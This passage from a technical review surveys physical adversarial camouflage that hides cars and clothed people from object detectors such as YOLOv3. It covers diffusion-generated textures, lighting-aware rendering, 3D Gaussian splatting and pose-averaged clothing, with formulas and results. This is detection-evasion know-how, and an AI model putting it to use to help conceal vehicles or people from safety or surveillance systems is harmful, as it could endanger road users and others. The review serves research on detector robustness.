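Ratings were higher from farther away and in brighter light, and choosing the best viewing conditions could raise them by up to 34.73%. The viewing angle also made a significant difference, but the background did not. It is unclear which angles looked best because the paper describes eight pitch angles and four yaw angles, whereas the supplement, *Supplementary Materials for Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World* (2023), lists them the other way round.

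The conditions also affected some attacks more than others. Universal Physical Camouflage got better ratings overall than AdvCam, an attack that imitates a chosen style, but AdvCam did better at 10 metres and from some directions. A survey that shows each car from only one position can therefore rank the wrong attack first, even if it tests all the attacks under the same conditions. Li and colleagues recommend reporting ratings under several conditions.

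The choice of picture had a smaller effect. Ratings rose by 8.09% when a cat replaced the bird in Universal Physical Camouflage, and by 5.04% when a cat replaced the smiley face in DAS. Since none of the attacks averaged more than 2.77 out of 5, these gains are probably about 0.2 points or less.

### Automatic naturalness scores

Surveys are slow and expensive, so Li and colleagues tested whether software could predict the ratings. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

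$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_n d_n^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $d_n$ is the difference between an image's rank by human rating and its rank by the automatic score. Perfect agreement gives 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If a program puts the most natural of five cars in fourth place but otherwise keeps the right order, the squared differences add up to 12 and the correlation is 0.4.

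The best existing measure was structural similarity (SSIM), a common formula for comparing the local brightness, contrast and patterns of two images. LPIPS compares images using the internal features of a neural network. The other two rows show networks that Li and colleagues trained on their own ratings.

| Automatic score | Simulated cars | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.10 | −0.27 |
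| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Standard network (ResNet50) | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Li and colleagues' network | 0.75 | 0.43 |

Their network predicts a probability for each rating from 1 to 5 and averages them, which lets it learn how much people disagreed. It is also trained to rely on the parts of the picture that people looked at. These additions raised the correlation from 0.69 to 0.75, but suitable training data mattered far more. The standard network without them reached only 0.11 when trained on ratings of general image quality.

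None of the scores worked well on the 504 real photographs. A correlation of 0.43 is too low to settle which of two similar paint schemes looks more natural, so researchers still need to ask people.

### Textures from a text prompt

*CNCA* describes the Customizable and Natural Camouflage Attack, which uses a diffusion model to generate the car's paint design. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains, usually guided by a text prompt. CNCA uses Stable Diffusion, a public model trained on a vast collection of captioned pictures, with prompts such as "colorful graffiti" or "zebra strips" [sic].

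Stable Diffusion turns the prompt into numerical features, $F_{\text{txt}}$. CNCA adds a second set, $F_{\text{adv}}$, and searches for values that make the resulting texture fool the detector:

$$T=G\big([\kappa(F_{\text{adv}}),\,F_{\text{txt}}]\big),\qquad \kappa(F)_i=\min\big(\max(F_i,-\tau),\,\tau\big)$$

Here $G$ is the fixed diffusion model and $T$ is the texture. The function $\kappa$ keeps every adversarial value between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. With $\tau=0.5$, for example, a value of 0.8 becomes 0.5. A small $\tau$ keeps the input close to the original prompt, so the picture should stay close to what the prompt describes.

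Each round of the attack generates a texture in 20 diffusion steps, renders it on an Audi e-tron and runs YOLOv3 on the result. The attack then traces the gradient back through the renderer and the diffusion model to $F_{\text{adv}}$, and this takes more computing than changing pixels directly. The team also rearranged the car's UV map so that neighbouring parts of the body lie next to each other where possible. Otherwise, a coherent picture on the map would be scattered across the car.

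The table shows average precision (AP) in CARLA, averaged across six detectors, and naturalness ratings on a scale of 1 to 5 from 45 people, most of whom knew little about adversarial attacks.

| Paint | Average AP | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 0.779 | 4.68 |
| Random pattern | 0.678 | – |
| DAS | 0.723 | 2.05 |
| FCA | 0.650 | 2.11 |
| DTA | 0.541 | 1.86 |
| ACTIVE | 0.504 | 1.84 |
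| CNCA | 0.495 | 2.84 |

CNCA was about as strong as ACTIVE and was rated one point more natural, but its rating was still much closer to those of the other attacks than to the ordinary car's. ACTIVE's low rating suggests that a smoothness penalty does little for naturalness, although *ACTIVE* reports that combining it with the background-colour penalty made the texture softer and less garish. The survey had no ordinary car with graffiti or a colourful wrap, so it can't show whether people disliked the adversarial changes or just colourful cars.

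The detector comparison probably favours CNCA slightly, because the team optimised CNCA for the car and the 16 simulated weather conditions used in the test, but used the published textures for the other attacks.

The attack's strength varied somewhat with the prompt. YOLOv3's AP was 0.712 for the ordinary car, 0.479 for yellow and black graffiti, 0.486 for a snake texture and 0.561 for zebra stripes. Zebra stripes may leave the attack less freedom because people expect two colours in a regular arrangement.

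The team also tested CNCA on a 1:12 model car, taking 96 photographs of each paint scheme. AP fell from 0.705 to 0.363 for YOLOv3 and from 0.917 to 0.692 for RetinaNet, another detector. The published results compare CNCA only with an ordinary model car.

### When a tighter limit helps both goals

The CNCA team varied $\tau$ for the prompt "yellow black graffiti" and asked people to rank the five resulting textures by how natural they looked and how well they fitted the prompt. Higher scores are better.

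| Limit $\tau$ | YOLOv3's AP | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.606 | 4.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 0.479 | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.481 | 1.46 |
| None | 0.520 | 1.71 |

*CNCA* reports that a looser limit makes the attack stronger but less natural, though this holds only between 0.1 and 0.5. Beyond 0.5, the attack became both weaker and less natural. A perfect search would never do worse with a looser limit, so the most likely explanation is that the search works poorly once the input is far from what the diffusion model was trained on. Keeping the texture natural can therefore help the attack, at least up to a point, although these figures come from a single prompt.

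### Matching the colour of the ground

In *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2024; not the group behind the eye-tracking study) also used a diffusion-style generator. Their attack, FPA, uses no text prompt and optimises the generator's weights. It uses the generator mainly to search more effectively for a strong texture, whereas CNCA relies on what a fixed model has learned about ordinary pictures.

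It worked well for that purpose. YOLOv5's AP was 0.493 when they optimised the texture's pixels directly and 0.088 when they used the generator. The result still looks like an abstract adversarial pattern, so FPA has an optional penalty that pulls the texture towards the colours of the background:

$$L_{CR}=\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\big[(T_{ij}-u_l)^2+(T_{ij}-u_h)^2\big]$$

The penalty pulls every pixel towards the background's average colour $c$, whatever the value of $r$. The limits $u_l=c-r$ and $u_h=c+r$ are supposed to allow some variation, but the expression in square brackets simplifies to $2(T_{ij}-c)^2+2r^2$, where the second term is constant.

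The penalty weakened the attack somewhat. Against YOLOv5, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 91% to 84% in a desert, from 93% to 87% on grass and from 88% to 85% on a highway. These tests used only ten background pictures per setting.

Li, Tan and colleagues consider surveys too subjective, so they measured concealment with SSIM and a comparison of colour histograms. By both measures, the penalty made the car more similar to its background. This is reasonable evidence that the colours match, but SSIM agreed only weakly with human ratings in the eye-tracking study, so it should not be read as a measure of what people notice. FPA's strongest results, including an AP of 0.442 for YOLOv5 on a 1:24 model car, come from a texture made without the concealment penalty.

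### Restyling cars in real photographs

In March 2026, Fang and colleagues created camouflage by editing photographs instead of using a 3D car model. They trained ControlNet, an add-on that makes a diffusion model follow the layout of an existing picture, to repaint the vehicle in a photograph while keeping its shape.

A moving car would need constant repainting to match its immediate surroundings, so the method also has a version that copies something typical of the whole scene, such as grass for cars on a highway or trees for cars in a parking lot.

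Training begins without a detector. One loss keeps the vehicle's pattern of light and dark close to the original, and another compares the vehicle with the reference area by their average features in a neural network. The features are averaged because a car and a patch of grass have different shapes and so no natural pixel-by-pixel match. A second stage then trains the system to make the detector label the vehicle as background, with a penalty for departing from the first-stage colours. Separating the stages helps because the system initially draws things other than vehicles. The detector correctly finds no vehicle in these images, so an attack loss at that point would reward the system for failing to draw one.

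Fang and colleagues tested the method on 728 aerial photographs of New Zealand from the LINZ collection and 400 photographs of vehicles from COCO. The table shows AP out of 100. ViTDet is a transformer-based detector.

| Photographs and detector | Unedited | Styled after surroundings | Styled after a scene concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINZ, Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| LINZ, ViTDet | 97.8 | 13.7 | 11.1 |
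| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 15.0 | 16.6 |
| COCO, ViTDet | 91.4 | 19.2 | 12.5 |

The best result for an earlier style-based attack in any of these tests was an AP of 59.6. Restyling alone left APs of 65 to 74 on COCO and 53 to 92 on LINZ, so most of the effect usually comes from the second stage, the attack on the detector.

These numbers aren't comparable with those for CNCA or ACTIVE, because a paint scheme has to work from every side with the same colours, while here each photograph gets its own edit, which has to work only from that camera position. In a test closer to real use, Fang and colleagues moved vehicles styled after a scene concept to five new backgrounds each without changing the paint. Faster R-CNN's AP was 38.2, compared with 99.5 for the unedited vehicles. The camouflage still worked, but each vehicle was seen from the same angle every time.

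People judged the style in two surveys. In the first, they chose which of three methods best matched the reference area, and preferred Fang and colleagues' method in 53.1% of cases for surroundings and 85.3% for scene concepts. But a car that closely matches a tree may look strange in a parking lot. The second survey asked which car looked most natural in its scene, and people chose the full method in 71.4% of cases on LINZ and 94.6% on COCO. However, the alternatives were weakened versions of the same method, and neither survey asked people to compare the edited car with an ordinary one.

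For a physical test, Fang and colleagues projected edited pictures onto small 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room and photographed them from beside the projector. All 15 attacks succeeded, but with high confidence thresholds of 0.948 for LINZ and 0.806 for COCO. In the COCO test, the detector's confidence reached about 0.7 for some vehicles styled after their surroundings, which would count as a detection at the common threshold of 0.5.

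Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model 3D geometry, materials or changes of viewpoint. The light and dark areas it preserves come from paint, shadows and reflections, and a single photograph doesn't show how much each contributes. The edited picture therefore shows how a camouflaged car should look from one position, but not what colour to paint each panel.

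## Simulating light and weather on vehicles, 2024–2026

The colours a camera records on a car depend on the paint, sunlight, shade, reflections and fog. A texture optimised under one light can therefore appear in quite different colours under another. Between 2024 and 2026, several research teams, mostly in China, tried to solve this with more realistic rendering and with optimisation methods that focused more on the views where a texture kept failing.

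### How light changes a texture

*ACTIVE* models lighting as $M\eta+F$. The scene can cause problems by scaling the paint's brightness $\eta$ by $M$ and by adding light $F$, such as glare.

Suppose a pattern has a patch of brightness 0.8 next to one of 0.2. In fog, the multiplier $M$ might be 0.4 and the added light $F$ 0.5, so the camera records 0.82 and 0.58, and the difference shrinks from 0.60 to 0.24. In strong sun, $M$ might be 1.5 and $F$ zero. Pale patches of 0.7 and 0.9 would then reach 1.05 and 1.35, but the maximum recorded brightness is 1, so both turn white and the edge between them disappears.

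Many attacks account for changes in lighting only by randomly adjusting the brightness and contrast of the finished image. This alters the whole car uniformly, whereas real sunlight can brighten the roof and leave the doors in shade. Li, Tan and colleagues gave this as a reason for varying the light and surface material inside FPA's renderer instead.

In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025; a different group from Liang, Luo and Yuan) measured how weather affects several textures. The table shows YOLOv3's average precision (AP), out of 100, for an Audi e-tron in the CARLA simulator. RAUCA and gradient calibration are newer attacks, described below.

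| Paint | Noon | Sunset | Night | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92 | 90 | 92 | 79 | 94 |
| FCA | 67 | 53 | 74 | 60 | 65 |
| ACTIVE | 50 | 32 | 38 | 27 | 43 |
| RAUCA (first version) | 30 | 13 | 27 | 16 | 25 |
| Gradient calibration | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

YOLOv3 detected the plain car about equally well at noon, at sunset and at night, so the differences between those times of day come from the textures. Its AP on the car with RAUCA's texture was more than twice as high at noon as at sunset. Liang and colleagues attribute the differences to overexposure at noon and poor visibility at night.

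### RAUCA and its multi-weather training set

*Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of an attack called RAUCA. Both draw the car in two steps. First, Kato and colleagues' renderer, which FCA also used, puts the texture on the 3D model under simple lighting. A neural network then estimates $M$ and $F$ from a CARLA picture of the same car in white, taken from the same position in the same weather. RAUCA uses $M$ and $F$ to add the scene's lighting.

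*ACTIVE* adds light in the same way as RAUCA, but RAUCA uses a UV map instead of triplanar mapping. The UV map is meant to keep the texture in the same place during optimisation as on the finished car.

To train the network, Zhou and colleagues compare its results with CARLA pictures of the car in other colours. They multiply the error by the ratio of total pixels to car pixels, so that distant cars matter as much as near ones. If the car fills a twentieth of the picture, for example, the error is multiplied by 20.

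The second version of RAUCA is "end-to-end", meaning it optimises the UV map directly. Earlier attacks that used Kato and colleagues' renderer optimised a small block of colours for each triangle and then converted the blocks into a UV map. This conversion stretched and reshaped the texture.

Passing gradients from the blocks back to the map isn't enough by itself. The renderer fills each point of a block from the four nearest pixels of the map. If a block has 64 points and its triangle covers 1,000 pixels of the map, at most 256 of those pixels receive a gradient, and the rest keep their random starting colours. Zhou and colleagues therefore reversed the procedure. Each pixel $x$ of the map now spreads its colour over the eight nearest points of the block, and each point $p$ takes a weighted average of what it receives:

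$$T(p)=\frac{\sum_x w_{x,p}\,\mathrm{UV}(x)}{\sum_x w_{x,p}}$$

If a point receives brightness 0.9 with weight 0.6 and brightness 0.3 with weight 0.2, its weighted average brightness is 0.75. Every pixel of the map now receives a gradient, but the block still has only 64 points, so the renderer can't show finer detail than before.

Zhou and colleagues tested what each change contributed. With the original renderer, AP averaged 0.201 over six detectors. Adding scene lighting accounted for most of the improvement, lowering AP to 0.091, and optimising the map directly lowered it only slightly further, to 0.082.

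Training the textures also requires pictures with varied weather. The first training set had 40,960 pictures, which showed the car at 20 places from 128 fixed viewpoints under each combination of four sun heights and four fog densities. Two of the sun heights were below the horizon and equally dark in CARLA, so the second set replaced one of them. The second set also shifted the cameras randomly and gave the car a surface like a printed sticker's instead of car paint.

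A texture made from pictures with a single kind of weather had an average AP of 0.233. The first multi-weather set lowered this to 0.17, and the second to 0.082. Only the first drop isolates the effect of varied weather. The second, larger drop combines the effects of the better choice of sun positions and the new cameras and surface, which Zhou and colleagues didn't test separately.

They also tested the textures in 16 kinds of weather not used in the optimisation. AP averaged 0.729 for the plain car, 0.591 for a random pattern, 0.230 for ACTIVE, 0.171 for the first version of RAUCA and 0.084 for the second. One of their pictures shows ACTIVE's texture failing in fog, which is probably not typical. In Liang and colleagues' test, ACTIVE's AP was lowest in fog, partly because even the plain car was harder to detect.

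Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels helped the attack. Without the penalty, AP was 0.160, about twice as high as with the weight Zhou and colleagues chose. Even a weight 10,000 times larger gave an AP of 0.109, so a smooth texture weakens this attack very little.

To use RAUCA on a new vehicle, an attacker has to retrain the network that estimates the light. Zhou and colleagues shortened the retraining by first training the network on seven objects, including a cube, three cars and a simple boat. Retraining for an aeroplane then took 24 passes through the data instead of 132.

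### Combining two renderers

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, used a simpler way to make the pictures more realistic. A physically based renderer imitates how light reflects off real materials, but it usually provides no gradients. Their attack, PAV-Camou, therefore takes the painted panels from a differentiable renderer and everything else, including the windows, wheels and street, from CARLA:

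$$I=P\cdot I_d+(1-P)\cdot I_p$$

Here $I_d$ and $I_p$ are the images from the differentiable and physically based renderers, and the mask $P$ is 1 on the painted panels and 0 elsewhere. In FCA, the simpler differentiable renderer produced even the unpainted parts of the car.

The attack finds the mask by rendering the car in two shades of grey, one for the painted panels and one for the rest, and separating them by brightness. It turns off all directional lights for this step because a reflection could make a dark area as bright as a light one.

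PAV-Camou still uses the simple renderer's lighting on the painted panels, with random changes in brightness and contrast, so it doesn't solve the problem of light on the paint itself.

Liu and colleagues also adjusted the UV map in the 3D modelling program Maya. Working outwards from the centre of each surface, they moved the map's points to minimise stretching and squeezing. This matters because a flat printed sticker can't stretch over a curved door the way a digital texture can.

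They tested both changes only on a 1:20 model car. Faster R-CNN found the car in 9.1% of video frames with the full method, 50.0% without the combined renderers and 45.5% without the adjusted map. The differences are large, but all the percentages are multiples of 1/88, so each probably comes from only 88 frames. A more natural-looking version did well in simulation, with an attack success rate of 76.8% compared with 89.8% for the ordinary version. However, Faster R-CNN found the model car with this pattern in 64.8% of frames.

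### Uneven sampling and conflicting views

Liang and colleagues' gradient calibration tries to correct two problems that can affect the optimisation even with a perfect renderer. The first is that a distant car covers few pixels in the picture. If a door has 10,000 pixels in the texture but only 400 in the picture, the renderer might read at most 1,600 of the texture's pixels. Only these receive a gradient, so distant views change scattered pixels in the texture, while close views change whole areas.

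Liang and colleagues give each unread pixel $p$ the gradient of the nearest pixel $q$ that the renderer did read, provided that $q$ is close enough:

$$\nabla_p=\begin{cases}\nabla_q & \text{if }\lVert p-q\rVert\le r\\ 0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the radius $r$ is too large, gradients spill over onto other parts of the car. The averaged copies of the texture that Laine and colleagues used for distant objects should have a similar effect, since they spread each gradient over all the texture pixels it covers. Liang and colleagues don't compare the two.

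The other difficulty is that different views can call for opposite changes to the same part of the texture. Each step of the optimisation uses a batch of views, and an ordinary attack averages their gradients. Liang and colleagues first sort the views by loss, starting with the one where the attack is doing worst. They then remove from each gradient $g_i$ whatever points along, or directly against, the gradients already processed:

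$$g_i^{\perp}=g_i-\sum_{j<i}\frac{g_i\cdot g_j^{\perp}}{\lVert g_j^{\perp}\rVert^2}\,g_j^{\perp}$$

For example, a texture might have only two pixels, with a gradient of (2, 0) in the hardest view and (−1, 1) in an easier one. The gradients have opposite signs for the first pixel, and a plain average gives (0.5, 0.5). The method changes the easier view's gradient to (0, 1) before averaging, which gives (1, 0.5) and doubles the improvement in the hardest view. However, the easier view's loss rises slightly, whereas the plain average would leave it unchanged.

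Both corrections strengthened the attack. Spreading out the gradients lowered YOLOv3's AP from 11.75 to 3.45, sorting and separating them lowered it to 8.63, and doing both lowered it to 2.16. For Faster R-CNN, which was not used in the optimisation, AP fell from 40.95 to 18.33, 31.63 and 14.57 respectively. Uneven sampling, which the first correction addresses, was therefore the bigger problem. The two corrections made each step about 23% slower.

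The attack was weakest when the camera was level with the car. YOLOv3's AP was 12.53 at that angle and at most 2.51 from any higher angle. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the uncovered tyres, which probably also explain why CAC is weak from the side.

Their method beat the first version of RAUCA in all five kinds of weather, although it does not model how light falls on the paint. More thorough optimisation may partly make up for unrealistic light, presumably because a texture that fools the detector by a wide margin can lose some contrast and still work. The same group's *Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion* (2025) also addresses conflicts between views, by changing the weight of each gradient.

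### Building the car from photographs

All of these attacks need a 3D model of the car, and nearly all rely on CARLA. *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) replaces both with photographs. Its attack, PGA, uses 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS), the blob-based method that AdvTiles later used for clothed people. The researchers filmed a Volkswagen Golf Sportsvan from a drone and reconstructed the car and its surroundings from 282 frames.

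Each blob is densest at its centre $\mu$ and fades outwards:

$$g(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\Big)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ sets its size, shape and direction, so a blob can be round like a ball or flat like a coin. It also has an opacity and a colour. To draw a picture, the renderer projects the blobs onto the image and blends them from front to back:

$$C=\sum_i c_i\,a_i\prod_{j<i}(1-a_j)$$

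where $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $a_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. If the front blob has a brightness of 0.8 and an opacity of 0.7, and the one behind it has a brightness of 0.2 and an opacity of 0.9, the pixel's brightness is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.61. The reconstruction starts with a rough cloud of points and adjusts the blobs until the rendered pictures match the photographs. An attacker can use the same gradients to change the blobs' colours and fool a detector.

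### Why ordinary 3DGS paints a different car for each view

A shiny car changes colour slightly as the camera moves, so 3DGS lets the colour of each blob depend on the viewing direction. It does this with spherical harmonics, a set of standard functions on a sphere. With only the two simplest kinds, the colour seen from direction $d$ is

$$c(d)=k_0+k_1\cdot d$$

where $k_0$ is the same from everywhere and $k_1$ makes the blob brighter from one side. If $k_0$ is 0.5 and $k_1$ adds or subtracts 0.3, the blob's brightness is 0.8 from the right and 0.2 from the left. Ordinary paint can't do this. But an attack that is free to change $k_1$ will use it to show a different pattern to each camera, and the result is impossible to print.

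*ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) hides patterns in 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS) scenes that are visible only from certain directions, where they fool detectors. The attack changes the digital scene, so the patterns don't have to be reproducible in real paint.

PGA prevents the problem by changing only $k_0$. Blobs inside the car can also cause inconsistencies because they may show through from some directions and not others, so PGA uses penalties during reconstruction that pull the blobs onto the surface.

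The attack trains the texture on one view at a time and moves on as soon as the detector fails, so that easy views don't have too much influence on the texture. Before each change to the texture, it also adds faint background noise that makes the car easier to detect, so the texture can't depend on the background to hide the car. With both this noise and the consistent colours, AP averaged 22.9 out of 100 over four detectors, compared with 27.3 and 30.5 for reduced versions of the attack.

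Lou and colleagues ran this test on 1,440 CARLA pictures per texture, in sunny and cloudy weather. Most of the test used textures that cover only part of the car, which are cheaper to apply. The supplement to the PGA paper repeats the test with the whole body covered. The table shows AP averaged over the four detectors, four distances and both kinds of weather.

| Paint | Part of the car covered | Whole body covered |
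|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86 | 86 |
| ACTIVE | 58 | 15 |
| RAUCA (first version) | 44 | 11 |
| PGA | 23 | 6 |

Covering the whole car helped every attack, and it cut PGA's lead over RAUCA from 21 points to 5. ACTIVE and RAUCA were designed for full coverage, so the first column makes them look weaker than they are.

PGA also has penalties that keep the texture close to printable colours, to the main colours of the background and to the car's original colours. With the penalties at their chosen weight of 0.1, Faster R-CNN's AP was 2.5, but at a weight of 1 it was 88.0, about the same as for a plain car. Lou and colleagues tested no weights in between, so it is unclear how natural the texture could look before the attack stopped working.

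### Separating the paint from the light

PGA's colours are consistent, but they include the lighting in the original photographs. PGA represents a shaded door as a darker-coloured door, so it can't predict how that door would look in the sun.

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, solved this by storing the light separately. Each blob now has an albedo, which is the colour of the surface itself, along with a roughness, a measure of how metallic it is, and a normal, the direction it faces. The renderer calculates the light that leaves the surface towards the camera:

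$$L_o(\omega_o)=\int f_r(\omega_i,\omega_o)\,L_i(\omega_i)\,(\omega_i\cdot n)\,d\omega_i$$

The integral adds the light $L_i$ arriving from every direction $\omega_i$ above the surface. The factor $\omega_i\cdot n$ reduces the contribution of light arriving at a shallow angle, and $f_r$ describes how much of that light the material reflects in the camera's direction $\omega_o$. For a matt surface, the result is the albedo times the total light. For example, paint with an albedo of 0.6 appears as 0.72 under light of 1.2 and as 0.30 under light of 0.5.

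The attack changes only the albedo, which is the same from every direction. This removes the cause of the inconsistency, because reflections still vary with the viewpoint but the pattern cannot. It also lets the attack place the car under a different sky at each step, using an environment map (an image of the light arriving from all directions).

This worked for the car but not for the whole scene. The photographs show the edges of a street from only a few directions, so the reconstruction there couldn't separate materials from light and filled with stray blobs. R-PGA therefore relights only the car in 3D. An image-translation network then repaints the background to match, using the original background, the new light and the change in the car's appearance. Lou and colleagues trained this network on 21,600 pairs of CARLA images, so the attack still depends on the simulator for its backgrounds.

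### Sampling the hard configurations more often

Lou and colleagues noticed that three older attacks failed from many of the same angles. They concluded that some combinations of angle, distance and light make the attack harder for any texture, because of the car's shape and the parts the texture doesn't cover. Expectation over transformation (EoT) normally samples all combinations equally, so the average loss can be low even if the attack nearly always fails in a few of them.

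R-PGA keeps a difficulty score $s_i$ for every configuration. After each visit, it mixes the old score with the latest loss $L$, and it then chooses the next configurations with probability $P_i$:

$$s_i\leftarrow\mu s_i+(1-\mu)L,\qquad P_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose two configurations have scores equal to their losses, 1 and 3, and the temperature $\tau$ is 1. Their probabilities are then $e^1/(e^1+e^3) = 0.12$ and $e^3/(e^1+e^3) = 0.88$. If the harder configuration's loss falls to 1 on the next visit, R-PGA's setting of $\mu=0.5$ lowers its score to 2 and its probability to 0.73. Every score starts at a high value, such as 10, so the attack tries nearly all configurations before it favours the hard ones.

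The actual preference for hard configurations may be much milder than in this example. The loss is the detector's confidence score for the car, which is at most 1 for a single picture. If R-PGA calculates the loss separately for each picture, the hardest configuration is eventually at most $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as the easiest.

Lou and colleagues prove that sampling in this way is equivalent, on average, to lowering

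$$J=\tau\log\sum_i e^{L_i/\tau}$$

which is never below the largest loss. For losses of 1 and 3, $J$ is 3.13. The proof uses the current losses, while the attack uses running averages, so the equivalence is only approximate. $J$ can also exceed the largest loss by up to $\tau\log q$ for $q$ configurations. With 1,000 configurations, that is 6.9, which makes the guarantee very weak for losses between 0 and 1.

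### R-PGA's results in CARLA

The main test used 4,320 CARLA images per texture, covering six weather conditions, four distances, ten camera heights and 18 directions around the car. Lou and colleagues optimised R-PGA against YOLOv3. The table shows AP on a scale from 0 to 1. PVT is a transformer-based detector. Most of the published means over the six detectors are slightly lower than the means calculated from the individual results, so the last column gives the recalculated values.

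| Paint | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | PVT | Published mean | Recalculated mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.525 | 0.571 | 0.731 | 0.613 | 0.630 |
| ACTIVE | 0.193 | 0.146 | 0.416 | 0.238 | 0.255 |
| Gradient calibration | 0.121 | 0.122 | 0.356 | 0.179 | 0.194 |
| PGA | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.338 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| RAUCA (end-to-end) | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.404 | 0.133 | 0.140 |
| R-PGA | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.252 | 0.068 | 0.068 |

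R-PGA had the lowest AP on every detector, and correcting the means doesn't change the ranking. The end-to-end version of RAUCA did better than gradient calibration here, so modelling light seems to help once the optimisation is good enough.

The plain car's AP is low because the camera angles extend to directly overhead, where detectors rarely recognise cars. In a similar test, Liu and colleagues found that a detector labelled a car seen from above as a "cell phone". Some of the pictures are therefore of little use for judging any of the textures.

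Lou and colleagues also removed each part of R-PGA in turn. Separating paint from light mattered most: the mean AP rose from 0.068 to 0.126 without it, compared with 0.107 without rendering the car and background together and 0.097 without sampling hard configurations.

Lou and colleagues reconstructed this car from CARLA pictures to make the comparison fair, so the CARLA test can't show whether reconstructing a car from real photographs brings a texture closer to reality. The very low AP values also didn't hold in harder tests, where R-PGA's AP was 0.284 on a printed model car and at least 0.67 against the larger detectors GLIP and DINO in simulation.

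## Clothing on freely moving bodies, 2025–2026

Unlike a car, a person changes shape while moving. AdvCaT's optimisation slightly shifted and stretched the clothes on its 3D figure but did not move the figure's limbs. From 2025, several teams added moving bodies to the optimisation.

An adversarial texture's effect depends on how its parts are arranged in the image. When someone stands with their arms down, a camera in front records the sleeves beside the chest, and the optimisation fits the colours to that arrangement. Raising both arms moves the sleeves beside the head and uncovers the sides of the shirt. Crouching brings the thighs in front of the stomach, and a swinging arm covers part of the chest. Expectation over transformation (EoT) optimises a texture only for the kinds of view it samples. A thin-plate spline can shift the print slightly across the body, but it can't simulate a forearm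 covering the print.

In *AdvSerial* (2026), Huang, Ren and colleagues, a different group from the makers of Universal Physical Camouflage, measured this effect on printed clothes. They recorded ten videos, five indoors and five outdoors, each with six kinds of movement. A small version of YOLOv5 detected people in ordinary clothes every time. The table shows its detection rates, in per cent, for people in three adversarial outfits.

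| Outfit | Standing | Turning | Sneaking | Running | Walking | Swinging arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture | 8 | 22 | 17 | 49 | 53 | 61 |
| AdvReal | 14 | 23 | 12 | 42 | 57 | 52 |
| AdvSerial | 9 | 18 | 8 | 16 | 36 | 29 |

AdvTexture hid a standing person about as well as AdvSerial did, but it failed more than half the time when the person walked. Huang and colleagues think that moving limbs hide parts of the pattern and expose uncovered parts of the body. That can't be the whole explanation, because the detector found runners less often than walkers in all three outfits.

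### A body model with a replaceable texture

Li, Liang and Xiao (2025; not the group behind the eye-tracking study), in *UV-ATTACK*, replaced the fixed 3D figure with a neural radiance field (NeRF). This is a neural network that gives a colour and a density for any point in space. To draw a pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours along it:

$$C(r)=\int T(t)\,\sigma(r(t))\,c(r(t),d)\,dt,\qquad T(t)=\exp\Big(-\int_{t_n}^{t}\sigma(r(s))\,ds\Big)$$

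Here $r(t)$ is the point at distance $t$ along the ray, $\sigma$ is the density there, $c$ is the colour seen from direction $d$, and $t_n$ is where the ray starts. $T(t)$ is the fraction of light from that point that reaches the camera. A dynamic NeRF also takes a body pose as input, so it can draw a person in poses that nobody has photographed.

An ordinary NeRF stores the colours in its network weights, which makes it slow to change someone's clothes. With three other dynamic models, this took between about 15 minutes and 10 hours. UV-Attack uses a model called UV-Volume, which takes less than half a second. For each pixel, UV-Volume predicts which body part the camera would record and where on that part's flat texture the point lies. The renderer then looks up the colour:

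$$\hat C(r)=\sum_{k}\hat P_k(r)\,\hat C_k(r)$$

where $\hat P_k$ is the weight for body part $k$ and $\hat C_k$ is the colour from its texture. At the edge of a sleeve, a pixel might be 80% arm, with a brightness of 0.5, and 20% torso, with a brightness of 0.9, which gives 0.58. The pose determines where each part appears, and the attacker can change the texture separately. Li and colleagues also removed the viewing direction from the colour calculation, so the clothes have the same pattern from every side.

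### Averaging over poses

UV-Attack describes a pose with 72 numbers, mostly joint rotations. Li and colleagues collected poses from videos of the person and from MPII, a public set of photographs labelled with body positions. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the poses as several overlapping clusters, and drew new poses from it. A final step keeps each number within its allowed range:

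$$\theta=a\tanh(u)+b$$

where $u$ comes from the mixture model, and $a$ and $b$ are half the width and the middle of the range. For a knee that bends between 0 and 140 degrees, both are 70. A value of $u=0$ then gives 70 degrees, $u=1$ gives 123 and $u=3$ gives just under 140. Within each cluster, the 72 numbers vary independently, so some of the sampled poses may be ones that people rarely adopt.

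The optimisation minimises

$$\min_{z}\;\mathbb E_{\theta,\eta,\lambda,b}\big[\mathrm{Conf}_{i^*}(x)\big]$$

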